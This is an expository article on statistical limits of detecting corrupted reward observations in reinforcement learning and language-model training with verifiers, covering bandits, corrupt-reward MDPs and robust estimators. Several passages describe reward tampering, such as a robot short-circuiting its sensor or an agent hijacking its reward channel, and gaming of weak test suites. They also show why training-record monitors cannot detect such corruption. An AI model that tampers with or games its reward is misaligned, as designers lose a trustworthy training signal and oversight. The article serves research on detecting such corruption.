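# Statistical limits on detecting corrupted reward observations during training

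## Reward observations, corruption and four questions about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. After each action, the learner receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get high rewards more often. The *true reward* is the one the designers intend, such as a point for a clean room or a correct proof. The learner receives and trains on only the *observed reward*, which can differ from the true one because of a broken sensor, a careless test, a hostile user or the learner itself. Whether anyone can detect such a difference from the observed rewards is a statistical question, and statisticians have worked on versions of it since the 1960s.

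### Three settings in which a reward drives learning

The *multi-armed bandit* takes its name from slot machines. A learner faces K options, called arms. In each of T rounds it picks one and receives a random reward, with no information about what the other arms would have paid. Arm $i$ has an average reward $\mu_i$ that the learner does not know. Take a website that can show one of two advertisements, where 10 percent of visitors would click on A and 7 percent on B. The site has to show both for a while to find out which is better, and each showing of B costs 0.03 clicks on average. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, add up such losses to get the *regret*,

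$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^\star - \mu_{i_t}),$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the average of the best arm and $i_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$. A site that shows B 200 times has a regret of 6 clicks. With honest rewards, good algorithms hold regret to something that grows only as the logarithm of T.

In a bandit, a choice has no effect on later options. A *Markov decision process* adds that effect. The world is always in one of a set of states, which carry rewards, and each action moves it to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A cleaning robot deciding whether to enter the kitchen has to consider the reward it can get there and where it can go next. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Regret is now the expected total true reward of the best policy for that world minus that of the robot's policy.

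Language models supply the most recent setting. A model that already writes fluently receives prompts with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a *verifier*, an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite, turns each response into a reward of 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe the usual procedure, group relative policy optimization. The model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, the verifier assigns them rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and each response gets an *advantage*

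$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The training signal comes entirely from comparing responses to the same prompt, which is why, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method usually runs with many samples per prompt.

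Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which two are correct, and the verifier accepts exactly those two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong response, all three accepted responses get +1.29, which is about a quarter less than the correct ones got before. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the procedure amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

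### Corruption and noise

If each observed reward equals the true one plus an independent error with mean zero and a typical size of 0.2, the average of 10,000 observations is off by about 0.002. If every error is instead +0.2, the average is 0.2 too high, however many observations there are. *Corruption* means any difference between observed and true reward that is not zero-mean noise. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) models an observed reward as the sum of the chosen action's average reward, a random term with mean zero, and a separate corruption term $c_t$.

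Random errors can have a nonzero mean. If a verifier gives a random tenth of correct answers 0 instead of 1, and never gives a correct answer more than 1 to compensate, correct answers earn 0.9 on average. This is mild corruption under the definition above. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random because they depend only on whether the answer is correct. They call errors *systematic* when they depend on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword.

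Faulty sensors are the most obvious source of corruption. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They model this by adding a corruption function to a Markov decision process. The function takes the current state and the true reward and returns the observed reward. It always returns 1, the maximum, when the robot is in the shower, and returns the true reward in states where the sensor works.

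Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured a case of a leaky test suite by training the same models once against each of two test sets for MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming tasks. The original set has 3.1 tests per task on average, and the extended set has 105.4. A wrong program that passes three weak tests passes them every time the model writes it, so the error never averages out.

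Concern about malicious raters motivated much of the bandit theory. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly runs searches that bring up a certain advertisement but never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's replaces it. Fake restaurant reviews work the same way. Finally, a learner may alter its own score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that hijacks its reward channel and awards itself the maximum, a form of what is known in the safety literature as reward tampering.

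All of this assumes a definite true reward, which depends on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues cite a learner in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, which earned it points but lost it every race. Those points were a corrupt reward only if the designers wanted it to win races rather than collect points. Gupta and Joshi similarly observe that in mathematics, rewarding a correct answer reached through invalid steps is a verifier error only if the reward was meant for valid reasoning. Even a stricter check does not settle whether a reward was wrong. Zhang audited 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded but extra tests had failed, and could confirm only about 48 percent as wrong code.

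### Four questions

One can ask four questions about any record of rewards: whether it contains any corruption (*detection*), how much it contains, which observations are corrupt (*identification*), and whether the learner can do well despite the corruption (*tolerance*). Identifying the corrupt observations also tells us how many there are, and knowing how many there are tells us whether there are any. These implications don't hold in reverse. It can be possible for the learner to do well even when nobody can answer the first three questions.

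Nine honest visitors rate a restaurant 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale. The mean is 5, and so is the median, the middle value when the ratings are in order. The owner's cousin then adds two 7s, which raises the mean to 5.36 but leaves the median at 5. Somebody who has only the list cannot tell which of the three 7s is honest, and has no good reason to think that anybody cheated, because three 7s in eleven ratings are not unusual. If the cousin had instead entered 70 twice in a form that did not check its entries, the mean would have been 16.8 and the median still 5, but any reader would have struck out both entries.

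The median stayed at exactly 5 by luck; with finer ratings it would have moved a little. A single altered observation can move a mean arbitrarily far, as Kamath (2025) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, but it hardly moves the median.

Corruption can be detectable even when the corrupted rewards can't be identified. Suppose an uncorrupted verifier is known to accept half of a model's responses, independently of one another, and a log shows 5,600 acceptances in 10,000. Chance would almost never produce so many. But every accepted response gets a reward of 1 whether or not it deserved it, so the rewards alone don't show which acceptances are false. Around 600 rewards must have changed from 0 to 1, and there may be many more if the verifier also rejected good answers. For faint signals hidden among many measurements, *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale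 Inference* (2014) describes a range of cases in which a test can establish that signals exist but no method can recover them. For data with many coordinates, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, say the key difficulty is that outliers can shift the mean considerably without any one of them standing out.

Knowing the amount of corruption also does not always help. Suppose two arms have true average rewards of 0.55 and 0.50, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A learner told that exactly a tenth of each arm's rewards are corrupt may still be unable to find the better arm, because that tenth can shift an arm's average by more than the 0.05 difference between the arms.

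### False alarms, misses and the distance between two coins

A detector can raise a *false alarm*, by reporting corruption in uncorrupted rewards, or commit a *miss*, by failing to report corruption that is present. It can avoid all false alarms by never reporting corruption, or all misses by always reporting it, so the sum of the two error probabilities is a fairer measure than either alone.

Suppose an honest verifier accepts with probability 0.5 and a corrupt one with probability 0.6. After a single observation, the best rule is to raise the alarm if the verifier accepts. The false-alarm probability is then 0.5 and the miss probability is 0.4, for a sum of 0.9. The difference between this sum and 1 is the *total variation distance* between the two verifiers' output distributions, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.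 For two coins, this is the difference between their probabilities of heads, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) explains. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that for any two distributions, no test can bring the sum of the two error probabilities below one minus the total variation distance.

More tosses help because the relevant distance is between distributions of the whole record. With 100 tosses, the best rule is to raise the alarm at 56 heads or more. It gives a false alarm about 14 percent of the time and a miss about 18 percent, so the distance has grown from 0.1 to about 0.69. With 1,000 tosses, both error rates fall below one in a thousand. If the distance is zero for records of every length, the two situations are *indistinguishable*. However much data there is, the best rule's two error rates still add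 up to 1, which is no better than ignoring the data. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is true of some reward corruption.

### What a corrupter may see and change

Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that every observed reward lies within some small distance of the true one, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is at its maximum where the true reward is small or nil. The usual models therefore limit how many rewards are corrupt or the total amount of corruption. They also assume an adversary who does as much harm as possible within those limits. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds without one, for example against a software bug that stays within the same limits.

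Peter Huber proposed the oldest of these models in 1964 for measurements that follow an assumed bell curve only approximately, with a small share coming from somewhere else. Computer scientists later gave the corrupter more power. Bandit researchers were studying contamination by 2014, in a form that Gupta and colleagues call very restrictive because it rules out almost any corruption early in learning. The corrupt Markov decision process followed in 2017. In February 2018, *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, by Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, applied Huber's model to bandits. A month later, Lykouris and colleagues proposed a corruption budget for the whole run.

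In the table, $n$ is the number of observations and ε is the fraction that are corrupted. The first three definitions follow *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | What the corrupter knows | What the corrupter may change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | The honest distribution and the learner's algorithm, but none of the honest draws | Each observation comes, with probability ε, from a distribution of the corrupter's choice, independently of all the others |
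| Oblivious adversary | The same | A set of εn positions and their new values, both fixed before the honest draws; the values may depend on one another |
| Adaptive adversary | All n honest observations as well | Any εn of them, to anything |
| Budget C | The honest rewards of every arm up to and including the current round, the learner's past choices and its current probabilities, but not its current choice | Any rewards in any round, as long as the largest change in each round, summed over the run, stays within C |

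A corrupter can distort the acceptance rate more if it sees the rewards before choosing which ones to change. For example, an honest verifier would accept 60 of 100 responses, and a corrupter who controls a tenth of the rewards wants the acceptance rate to look as high as possible. An oblivious adversary has to choose ten positions in advance. About six of them would have been acceptances anyway, so the count rises only to about 64. Huber contamination gives the same figure on average. An adaptive adversary can see which responses were rejected, so it changes ten rejections to acceptances and raises the count to 70.

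Altschuler and colleagues split the adaptive case further. Their *prescient* adversary knows every reward, past and future, but can corrupt only observations picked at random, so it too would reach about 64. Their *malicious* adversary can also direct the corruption at particular rewards, and reaches about 70. Diakonikolas and Kane describe another intermediate model, in which the corrupter replaces the honest distribution with any other within total variation distance ε. It can therefore remove some honest observations as well as add false ones, which Huber's model does not allow. According to Canonne and colleagues, estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions takes no more samples against an adaptive adversary than against an oblivious one, but testing whether that mean is zero can take strictly more.

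The budget needs more explanation, because it behaves differently from a fraction. In symbols it requires

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r_t(a)| \le C,$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the honest reward of arm $a$ in round $t$ and $\tilde r_t(a)$ the reward after the corrupter has finished with it. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 this sum cannot exceed the number of corrupted rounds, so one can loosely read C as a count of bad rounds. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* has a stronger corrupter, who learns which action the learner has taken before deciding what to do to its reward, and whose budget covers only the changes to rewards actually received.

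A budget of 1,000 is a tenth of a run of 10,000 rounds and a thousandth of a run of a million. A learner can therefore outlast a fixed budget by running longer, whereas a fixed fraction corrupts the same share of every new batch of data. But a budget doesn't limit when the corruption happens, so the corrupter can use all of it in the opening rounds, when many bandit algorithms decide which arms to drop for good. Huber's corruption occurs at random times and can't be concentrated in this way. Some models combine a budget with a fixed fraction. Gupta and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which the corrupted share may not exceed a fixed fraction at any point in the run, which protects the early rounds too.

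The two measures also treat large errors differently. A fraction limits the number of errors but not their size. Altschuler and colleagues give the example of a salary survey with answers between zero and a million dollars, where corrupting a tenth of the answers could move the mean by roughly 100,000 dollars. A budget limits the total size of the changes, so one huge change uses as much of it as many small ones.

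Results stated with a corruption budget C define regret in different ways. Lykouris and colleagues compute it from the corrupted rewards, while Gupta and colleagues compute it from the true averages, which is the definition used here. Replacing corrupted rewards with honest ones changes the learner's total and the best arm's total by at most C each, so the two definitions differ by at most 2C, apart from ordinary noise. This difference is negligible when C is small but can change the conclusion when C is large.

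In many of the cases above, the amount of corruption depends partly on what the learner does, although using ε or C assumes it is fixed from outside. None of the robot's rewards are corrupt until it finds the shower, after which all of them are for as long as it stays there. The value of ε can change even when a verifier's error rates are constant, as they are in the model of language-model training in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). If the verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of correct ones, 15.5 percent of the rewards are corrupt when the model answers 30 percent of its prompts correctly, and 6.5 percent when it answers 90 percent correctly.

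## When corrupted and honest rewards produce the same data

### A single stream of passes and failures

Suppose a model answers 10,000 programming questions and its verifier accepts 6,200 of the answers. The model might get 62 percent of such questions right, with a verifier that makes no mistakes. Or it might get 50 percent right, with a verifier that also accepts a random 24 percent of the wrong answers, since 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.62. In both cases, each answer passes independently with probability 0.62, so collecting more results would not help distinguish the two explanations. The same is true of any other pass rate, because a verifier that makes no mistakes could produce any rate from 0 to 1, depending on the model and the questions.

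Patterns over time don't help either. A pass rate can jump from 40 to 90 percent because the rewards are corrupted or because the model has just learned a useful technique. A pass rate is evidence of corruption only if there is already reason to expect a different honest rate. Detection worked in the earlier example of 5,600 acceptances in 10,000 because the honest rate was known to be one half.

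The economists Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, treat the general case. Each observation is either the honest value or an erroneous one, and the analyst never learns which. With no further information, they show, the data put no restriction at all on the honest distribution. If the analyst knows that at most a fraction ε of the observations are wrong, the honest pass rate $p$ must lie close to the observed rate $\hat p$:

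$$\hat p - \varepsilon \;\le\; p \;\le\; \hat p + \varepsilon .$$

For an observed rate of 0.62 and an ε of 0.1, the honest rate is between 0.52 and 0.72, and every value in that range fits the data. The observed rate always lies inside the range, so an analyst who knows only the limit ε can never reject the hypothesis that all the data are honest, as Horowitz and Manski point out. The limit bounds how far corruption could have moved the rate, but it is not evidence that any corruption occurred. The published version of their paper, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), uses this point to criticize robust statistics for seeking a single good estimate of a quantity that even unlimited data would only narrow down to a range.

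### Two worlds and one record

The reasoning about the coin extends to records of any kind. Let $P_0$ be the probability distribution of the whole record in a world with honest rewards, and $P_1$ its distribution in a world with some corruption. A detector may be as elaborate as one likes, but in the end it raises the alarm on some records and not on others. Let $A$ be the set of records that trigger the alarm. The probability of a false alarm is $P_0(A)$, and the probability of a miss is $1 - P_1(A)$. Their sum is

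$$P_0(A) + 1 - P_1(A) \;=\; 1 - \big[P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

because no choice of $A$ can make the bracket larger than the total variation distance, TV. If the two distributions are the same, the bracket is zero for every choice of $A$, and the two errors add up to exactly 1. A detector that catches 90 percent of the corrupted runs then also raises the alarm on 90 percent of the honest ones. Tossing coins inside the detector changes nothing, since that only averages over detectors that all have the same sum. Nor does a longer record, as long as the two worlds also agree on the longer record.

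A small distance is a much less serious obstacle than a distance of zero. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* show this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, under the first of two distributions, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two give to an observation. The divergence for $n$ independent observations is $n$ times the divergence for one. Pinsker's inequality, in the simple form that the notes prove, says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of the divergence.

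Suppose designers know that an honest verifier would accept 50 percent of a model's answers and a corrupted one would accept 51 percent. The divergence for one answer is about 0.0002. For 100 answers it is 0.02, so the distance is at most 0.14 and the two error probabilities of any detector add up to at least 0.86, which makes detection close to hopeless. A larger sample solves this problem. With 100,000 answers, an alarm that triggers when the acceptance rate exceeds 50.5 percent has both error probabilities below one in a thousand. But if the divergence for one answer is zero, it is still zero after 100,000 answers, so collecting more of them does not help.

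### When the data suffice but the computation does not

A third obstacle is that the data may contain the answer but nobody can compute it in reasonable time. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in a review also called *High-Dimensional Statistics*, describe three regimes. In the impossible regime, no algorithm succeeds, however long it runs. In the hard regime, some method would succeed, but no known method does so in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the easy regime, efficient methods work.

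*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Kane, 2026) studies a problem that resembles learning from a training record with reliable prompts and unreliable rewards. The task is to predict a response from other measured quantities when an adaptive adversary can corrupt only the responses. Under Huber contamination, which can affect the other quantities as well, a constant corrupted fraction leaves an error that no amount of data removes. When only the responses are corrupt, Kane constructs an estimator whose error goes to zero even at a constant corrupted fraction. He also gives formal evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can match its accuracy.

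That evidence is weaker than a proof of hardness because it covers only two broad families of algorithms. Maleki and colleagues mention a case where such evidence made a problem look harder than it is. The problem is to find a hidden signal in a noisy four-dimensional array of side $p$. Lower bounds for one of these families suggest that an efficient algorithm needs about $p^3$ samples or more, but a known efficient method succeeds with about $p^2$. They also warn that a polynomial-time method can be useless in practice, and quote an estimate that one such method would need roughly a petabyte of memory for a problem with 100 variables.

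A better algorithm or a faster computer can sometimes overcome a computational limit, and more data can overcome a limit of sample size. None of these can distinguish two worlds in which the recorded data have the same distribution.

### Corrupt reward Markov decision processes

A learner also chooses what to observe next, and one might hope that clever exploration would expose a false reward. Everitt and colleagues proved that in general it doesn't. Their *corrupt reward Markov decision process* is the model from the shower example, with finitely many states, actions and reward levels between 0 and 1. If state $s$ has the true reward $\dot r(s)$ and the corruption function $f_s$, a learner in that state observes

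$$\hat r(s) = f_s(\dot r(s)).$$

The corruption function doesn't change over time, so a robot that goes back to the shower a thousand times gets the same false reading each time. The learner's only prior information is that its world belongs to some class of worlds. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across the worlds in that class.

Their no-free-lunch theorem applies to the class that contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with evenly spaced reward levels from 0 to 1. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot r(s)$, so the best states become the worst. The corruption function changes too, to $f^-_s(x) = f_s(1-x)$, which exactly cancels the reversal:

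$$f^-_s\big(1 - \dot r(s)\big) = f_s\big(1 - (1 - \dot r(s))\big) = f_s(\dot r(s)) = \hat r(s).$$

The learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If its average total true reward over $t$ steps is $G$ in the original world, it is $t - G$ in the mirror world.

Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy can get in the original world. The learner's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t - m$, so its regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ whatever the learner does, so at least one of them is at least $(M - m)/2$. $M - m$ is also the largest regret that any policy can have in the original world. Applying this to the world where $M - m$ is largest gives the theorem that the worst-case regret of any learner is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible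 learner.

Suppose a robot can spend each of 100 steps either in the shower, where its sensor reads 1, or baking cakes, where it reads 0.2. If the readings are honest, showering is worth 1 and baking 0.2. In the mirror world, where the true reward is 1 minus the reading, showering is worth 0 and baking 0.8.

| What the robot does | Regret if the readings are honest | Regret in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|
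| Always showers | 0 | 80 |
| Always bakes | 80 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin at each step | 40 | 40 |

The coin-tossing robot pays no attention to its rewards, and no learner has a smaller worst-case regret over these two worlds.

Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. The mirror image of an honest world is also an extreme case of corruption, since every observed reward in it is false except in states whose true reward is exactly one half. The case where only a few states can be corrupt is more interesting.

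### Few corrupt states in an easy environment

Everitt and colleagues divide the states into safe ones, where the designers have ensured that the reward is correct, and risky ones, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the learner can get from any state to any other and can stay where it is. High rewards are common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5, at least 90 percent have a true reward of at least 0.1, and so on.

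Limiting the number of corrupt states rules out some worlds. Suppose two risky states have readings of 0 and 1. If at most one reading is false, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, but not 1 and 0, which would require two false readings. The second state's true reward is still uncertain, but choosing that state is safe because it is at least as good as the first in all three remaining worlds. If both readings may be false, true rewards of 1 and 0 are possible again, and the second state is no longer a safe choice.

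Everitt and colleagues study two learners under these assumptions. One simply maximises observed reward, so it is no surprise that it ends up in the shower. The other is a Bayesian agent that tries to work out the true reward. It starts with a prior, a probability for each world in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and picks the actions with the highest expected *true* reward. It treats a high reading as evidence about the true reward and has no interest in the reading for its own sake. One would expect this agent to do much better. Their Theorem 16 shows that it need not. For any limit $q$ of two or more, there is a class of worlds that satisfies all the assumptions and in which both learners have a long-run regret per step of

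$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of risky states. Rewards never exceed 1, so this is nearly the largest regret possible.

The proof again uses a second world with the same readings, but this time only two states have different true rewards. Suppose there are ten risky states, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the learner can move from any of them to any other in one step. The Bayesian agent visits them all, decides that the state with the reading of 1 is probably the best, and stays there. In the second world, that state is really worth 0.1, the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1, and the other eight readings are correct. The agent sees the same readings, so it makes the same choice and gets 0.1 per step when it could have had 1.

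A more suspicious prior doesn't solve the problem. If the agent distrusts perfect scores and settles on the state with an observed reward of 0.9, there is a world where that state is worth 0.1 and the state with the lowest observed reward is worth 1. If it is suspicious enough to settle on the state with an observed reward of 0.1, it earns only 0.1 per step in the honest world. Adding states doesn't help either. With 1,000 risky states, two corrupt ones make up 0.2 percent of the total, and the regret per step is 0.999. The regret depends on whether the corruption affects the state where the agent ends up, which the corrupted fraction doesn't measure.

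The theorem, however, covers only the worst case. By construction, the Bayesian agent gets the highest average true reward of any policy when worlds are weighted by its prior. If worlds with two swapped states really are as rare as the prior implies, the agent will usually do well. The theorem also requires a prior that leads the agent to prefer one state to all the others. Almost all priors do this, but some that treat the states very evenly don't.

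What the agent lacks is any way to correct a bad prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two worlds by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the observations. For indistinguishable worlds this ratio is always 1:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{swapped}\mid\text{record})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{swapped})}\times 1 .$$

An agent that starts out believing the honest world is 1,000 times as likely as the swapped one will still believe this after a million steps. Everitt and colleagues attribute this to the learner being able to observe a state's reward only from within that state, so nothing contradicts a false high reading. If it could observe that reward from more than $2q$ different states, a majority vote would identify the true reward.

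### A complete record of training a language model

Training a language model produces far more data than a robot's reward readings, including the full text of every response. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask whether this data makes a difference. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier scores the model's responses. They suppose the verifier is a fixed rule $v(x,y)$ that gives 1 or 0 to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and that another fixed rule $c(x,y)$ determines whether the response is correct.

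The results rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only mistakes are *accepted errors*, wrong responses that get a reward of 1. The second is that the training record contains no information about correctness apart from the verifier's decisions. The record is otherwise as complete as possible, so the results would still hold with better logging. It includes all prompts, responses and rewards, along with the model's parameters, its probabilities and its gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusts the parameters.

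Any rule that marks every rejected response as wrong is compatible with these assumptions, no matter which accepted responses it marks as right or wrong. Moya and colleagues compare such rules while keeping the prompts, verifier, initial model and training algorithm the same.

Their Proposition 4.1, on detection, compares two rules for which responses are correct. Under one rule, every accepted response is correct, while under the other, some of the accepted responses that the model actually produces are wrong. If training is run once under each rule with the same random numbers, both runs start from the same model. Whenever their records agree up to some step, both runs draw the same next prompt, the model writes the same response, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update, because none of these depends on whether the response is correct. By induction,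 the records agree throughout training. Averaged over the random numbers, the record therefore has the same distribution under both rules, so the distance in the two-world argument is zero. Any monitor that works from the record raises the alarm equally often whether or not there are accepted errors.

In a simulated bandit, Moya and colleagues scored a single training run under two such rules. Correctness equaled the acceptance rate throughout under the first rule but differed from it under the second, although the information available during training was identical.

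Proposition 4.2 is about identification, and it holds even if somebody tells the monitor that accepted errors exist. Take a rule $c_1$ under which the model produces both correct responses and accepted errors. Then reverse its label on every accepted response, which gives the rule

$$c_2(x,y) = v(x,y) - c_1(x,y).$$

Under both rules, some accepted responses are errors. The rules produce the same record but disagree about every accepted response, so any label the monitor gives one is right under one rule and wrong under the other. If the monitor guesses at random, its error probabilities under the two rules add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

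Proposition 4.3 also rules out a guarantee of making wrong responses rarer without knowing which ones are wrong. Moya and colleagues define *selective control* as an adjustment to training that lowers the probability of accepted errors without lowering the probability of correct responses. Under $c_1$, such an adjustment has to make one group of responses rarer while preserving the other. Under $c_2$, it has to do the reverse. A controller that works from the record makes the same adjustment in both cases, so it cannot achieve selective control in both.

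This applies to a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the model from before training. By Pinsker's inequality, the penalty limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move from its value in the reference model, so errors that were rare stay fairly rare if the penalty is strong. But it doesn't control the direction of the change. In an example from Moya and colleagues, a related penalty pulls the odds between two accepted responses back to what they were in the reference model. The trained model already favours the correct response more than the reference model did, so the penalty makes the correct response less likely.

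The proofs don't need the first assumption, which helps the monitor by guaranteeing that every rejected response is wrong. Dropping it adds possible worlds but keeps the pairs of worlds that the proofs use. The results do depend on the second assumption, which is easy to violate. An audit brings in outside information, and so does an engineer who notices a wrong answer and repairs the test that accepted it.

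### Are the classes of possible worlds too wide?

An obvious objection to these theorems is that most of the worlds they consider are implausible. Moya and colleagues allow a rule under which 5 is a correct answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and 4 is not, provided that the verifier accepts both. The record contains the text of the question and the answers, so anyone can reject that rule by doing the addition. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues, where everything the designers seem to reward is really bad, are hardly more plausible.

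The objection is correct, and Moya and colleagues accept it. Their propositions show that no guarantee can hold for every compatible rule, but they say that a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. If knowledge of the task rules out one of the two worlds in a proof, that proof no longer applies, but the monitor's success then depends on that knowledge. In the example, the knowledge is arithmetic, which nobody disputes. If the response is a thousand-line program, the monitor depends on an assumption about what correct code looks like, and where that assumption is wrong, the mistake will not show up in the training record. Any detector that works must depend on an assumption that rules out some of the possible worlds, and its designers should state that assumption so that others can judge whether it holds.

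Economists have long had to do this with incomplete data. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the observation that "data alone do not suffice" for inference, and distinguishes assumptions that data can refute from those they cannot. Suppose the designers in the first example assume that at most a tenth of the rewards are corrupt and that the honest pass rate is no more than 0.5. If they observe a rate of 0.62 over a long stream, at least one of these assumptions is false, because with so little corruption the honest rate must be at least 0.52. The designers cannot tell from the stream which assumption is false. No record of this kind could contradict the assumption that unchecked answers are right as often as checked ones. Manski classifies the assumption that missing data resemble observed data as non-refutable.

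Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions but are harder to believe, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For the same stream, with at most a tenth of the rewards corrupt, the honest pass rate was between 0.52 and 0.72. If errors are also assumed to occur independently of the honest result, the bounds of Horowitz and Manski narrow to between 0.58 and 0.69. A weak test suite violates that assumption because it only turns failures into passes. If a tenth of all the rewards are such false passes, the honest rate is 0.52, which is below the narrower range.

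## How far a corrupted fraction can move an estimate of reward

The width of a range such as 0.58 to 0.69 for an honest pass rate depends on the corrupted fraction ε, what the corrupter can do, and how honest rewards can be distributed. The simplest case is a fixed data set of $n$ rewards for a single action, at most a fraction ε of which are corrupt. The task is to estimate the action's average true reward.

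### The mean, the median and the trimmed mean

Suppose a learner rewrites code to make it faster, and its reward is the number of milliseconds saved. Seven rewrites earn 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19 and 21, with a mean of 16.3. If a faulty clock turns the 21 into 21,000, the mean jumps to about 3,013, and a larger false value would raise it further.

The median of seven rewards is the fourth smallest, which is 16 both before and after the clock fails. A corrupter who controls three of the seven rewards does the most damage by replacing the three lowest with huge values. The uncorrupted rewards that remain are 16, 17, 19 and 21, so the median becomes 21, which is a poor estimate but still one of the uncorrupted rewards. If the corrupter controls a fourth reward, only three uncorrupted ones remain, so the fourth smallest is a corrupted one and the corrupter can make the median as large as it likes.

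The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. It drops the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest rewards and averages the rest. With $k = 2$, the seven honest rewards give the average of 15, 16 and 17, which is 16. If two huge values replace the 12 and the 14, trimming leaves 17, 19 and 21, with an average of 19. A third huge value would remain after trimming, and the estimate could then be off by any amount. *Minimax M-estimation under Adversarial Corruption* (Bhatt, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a refined version by Lugosi and Mendelson that splits the data in half. One half is used only to set a lower and an upper cut-off. The estimate is the average of the other half, after replacing any reward beyond a cut-off with that cut-off.

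The *breakdown point* of an estimator is the corrupted fraction at which its error becomes unbounded. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) instead use the largest fraction at which the error is still bounded. For seven rewards, this is 0 for the mean, 2/7 for the trimmed mean with $k = 2$, and 3/7 for the median. The notes prove that the $j$-th smallest of $n$ values has a breakdown point of $\min(j-1,\, n-j)/n$, because the estimate stays within the range of the honest values unless the corrupter can fill the $j$-th place and every place on one side of it. The minimum and the maximum therefore have a breakdown point of 0. The median has the highest breakdown point, which approaches one half as $n$ grows.

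### Why one half is the limit for a single answer

*Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives a sample of six numbers: 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, and the same three numbers with a large amount λ added to each. If λ is a million, the estimate should be about 1.5 if the three low numbers are uncorrupted, and about 1,000,001.5 if the three high ones are. Nothing in the sample shows which three are corrupted. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least about half a million in one of the two cases, and a larger λ raises that minimum.

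The general proof in *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* covers every estimator that rises by θ when one adds θ to all the data. Suppose such an estimator stays between $-M$ and $M$ however a corrupter replaces half of a given sample. If we add $3M$ to the whole sample, the estimate must lie between $2M$ and $4M$ however the corrupter replaces half of the shifted sample. But a data set made of half the original sample and half the shifted one is a corrupted version of both, so its estimate would have to be at most $M$ and at least $2M$, which is impossible. Corrupting half the sample can therefore move the estimate arbitrarily far.

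The condition on shifts excludes estimators that don't depend on the data. One that always returns 7 has a breakdown point of 1, since no corruption can move it.

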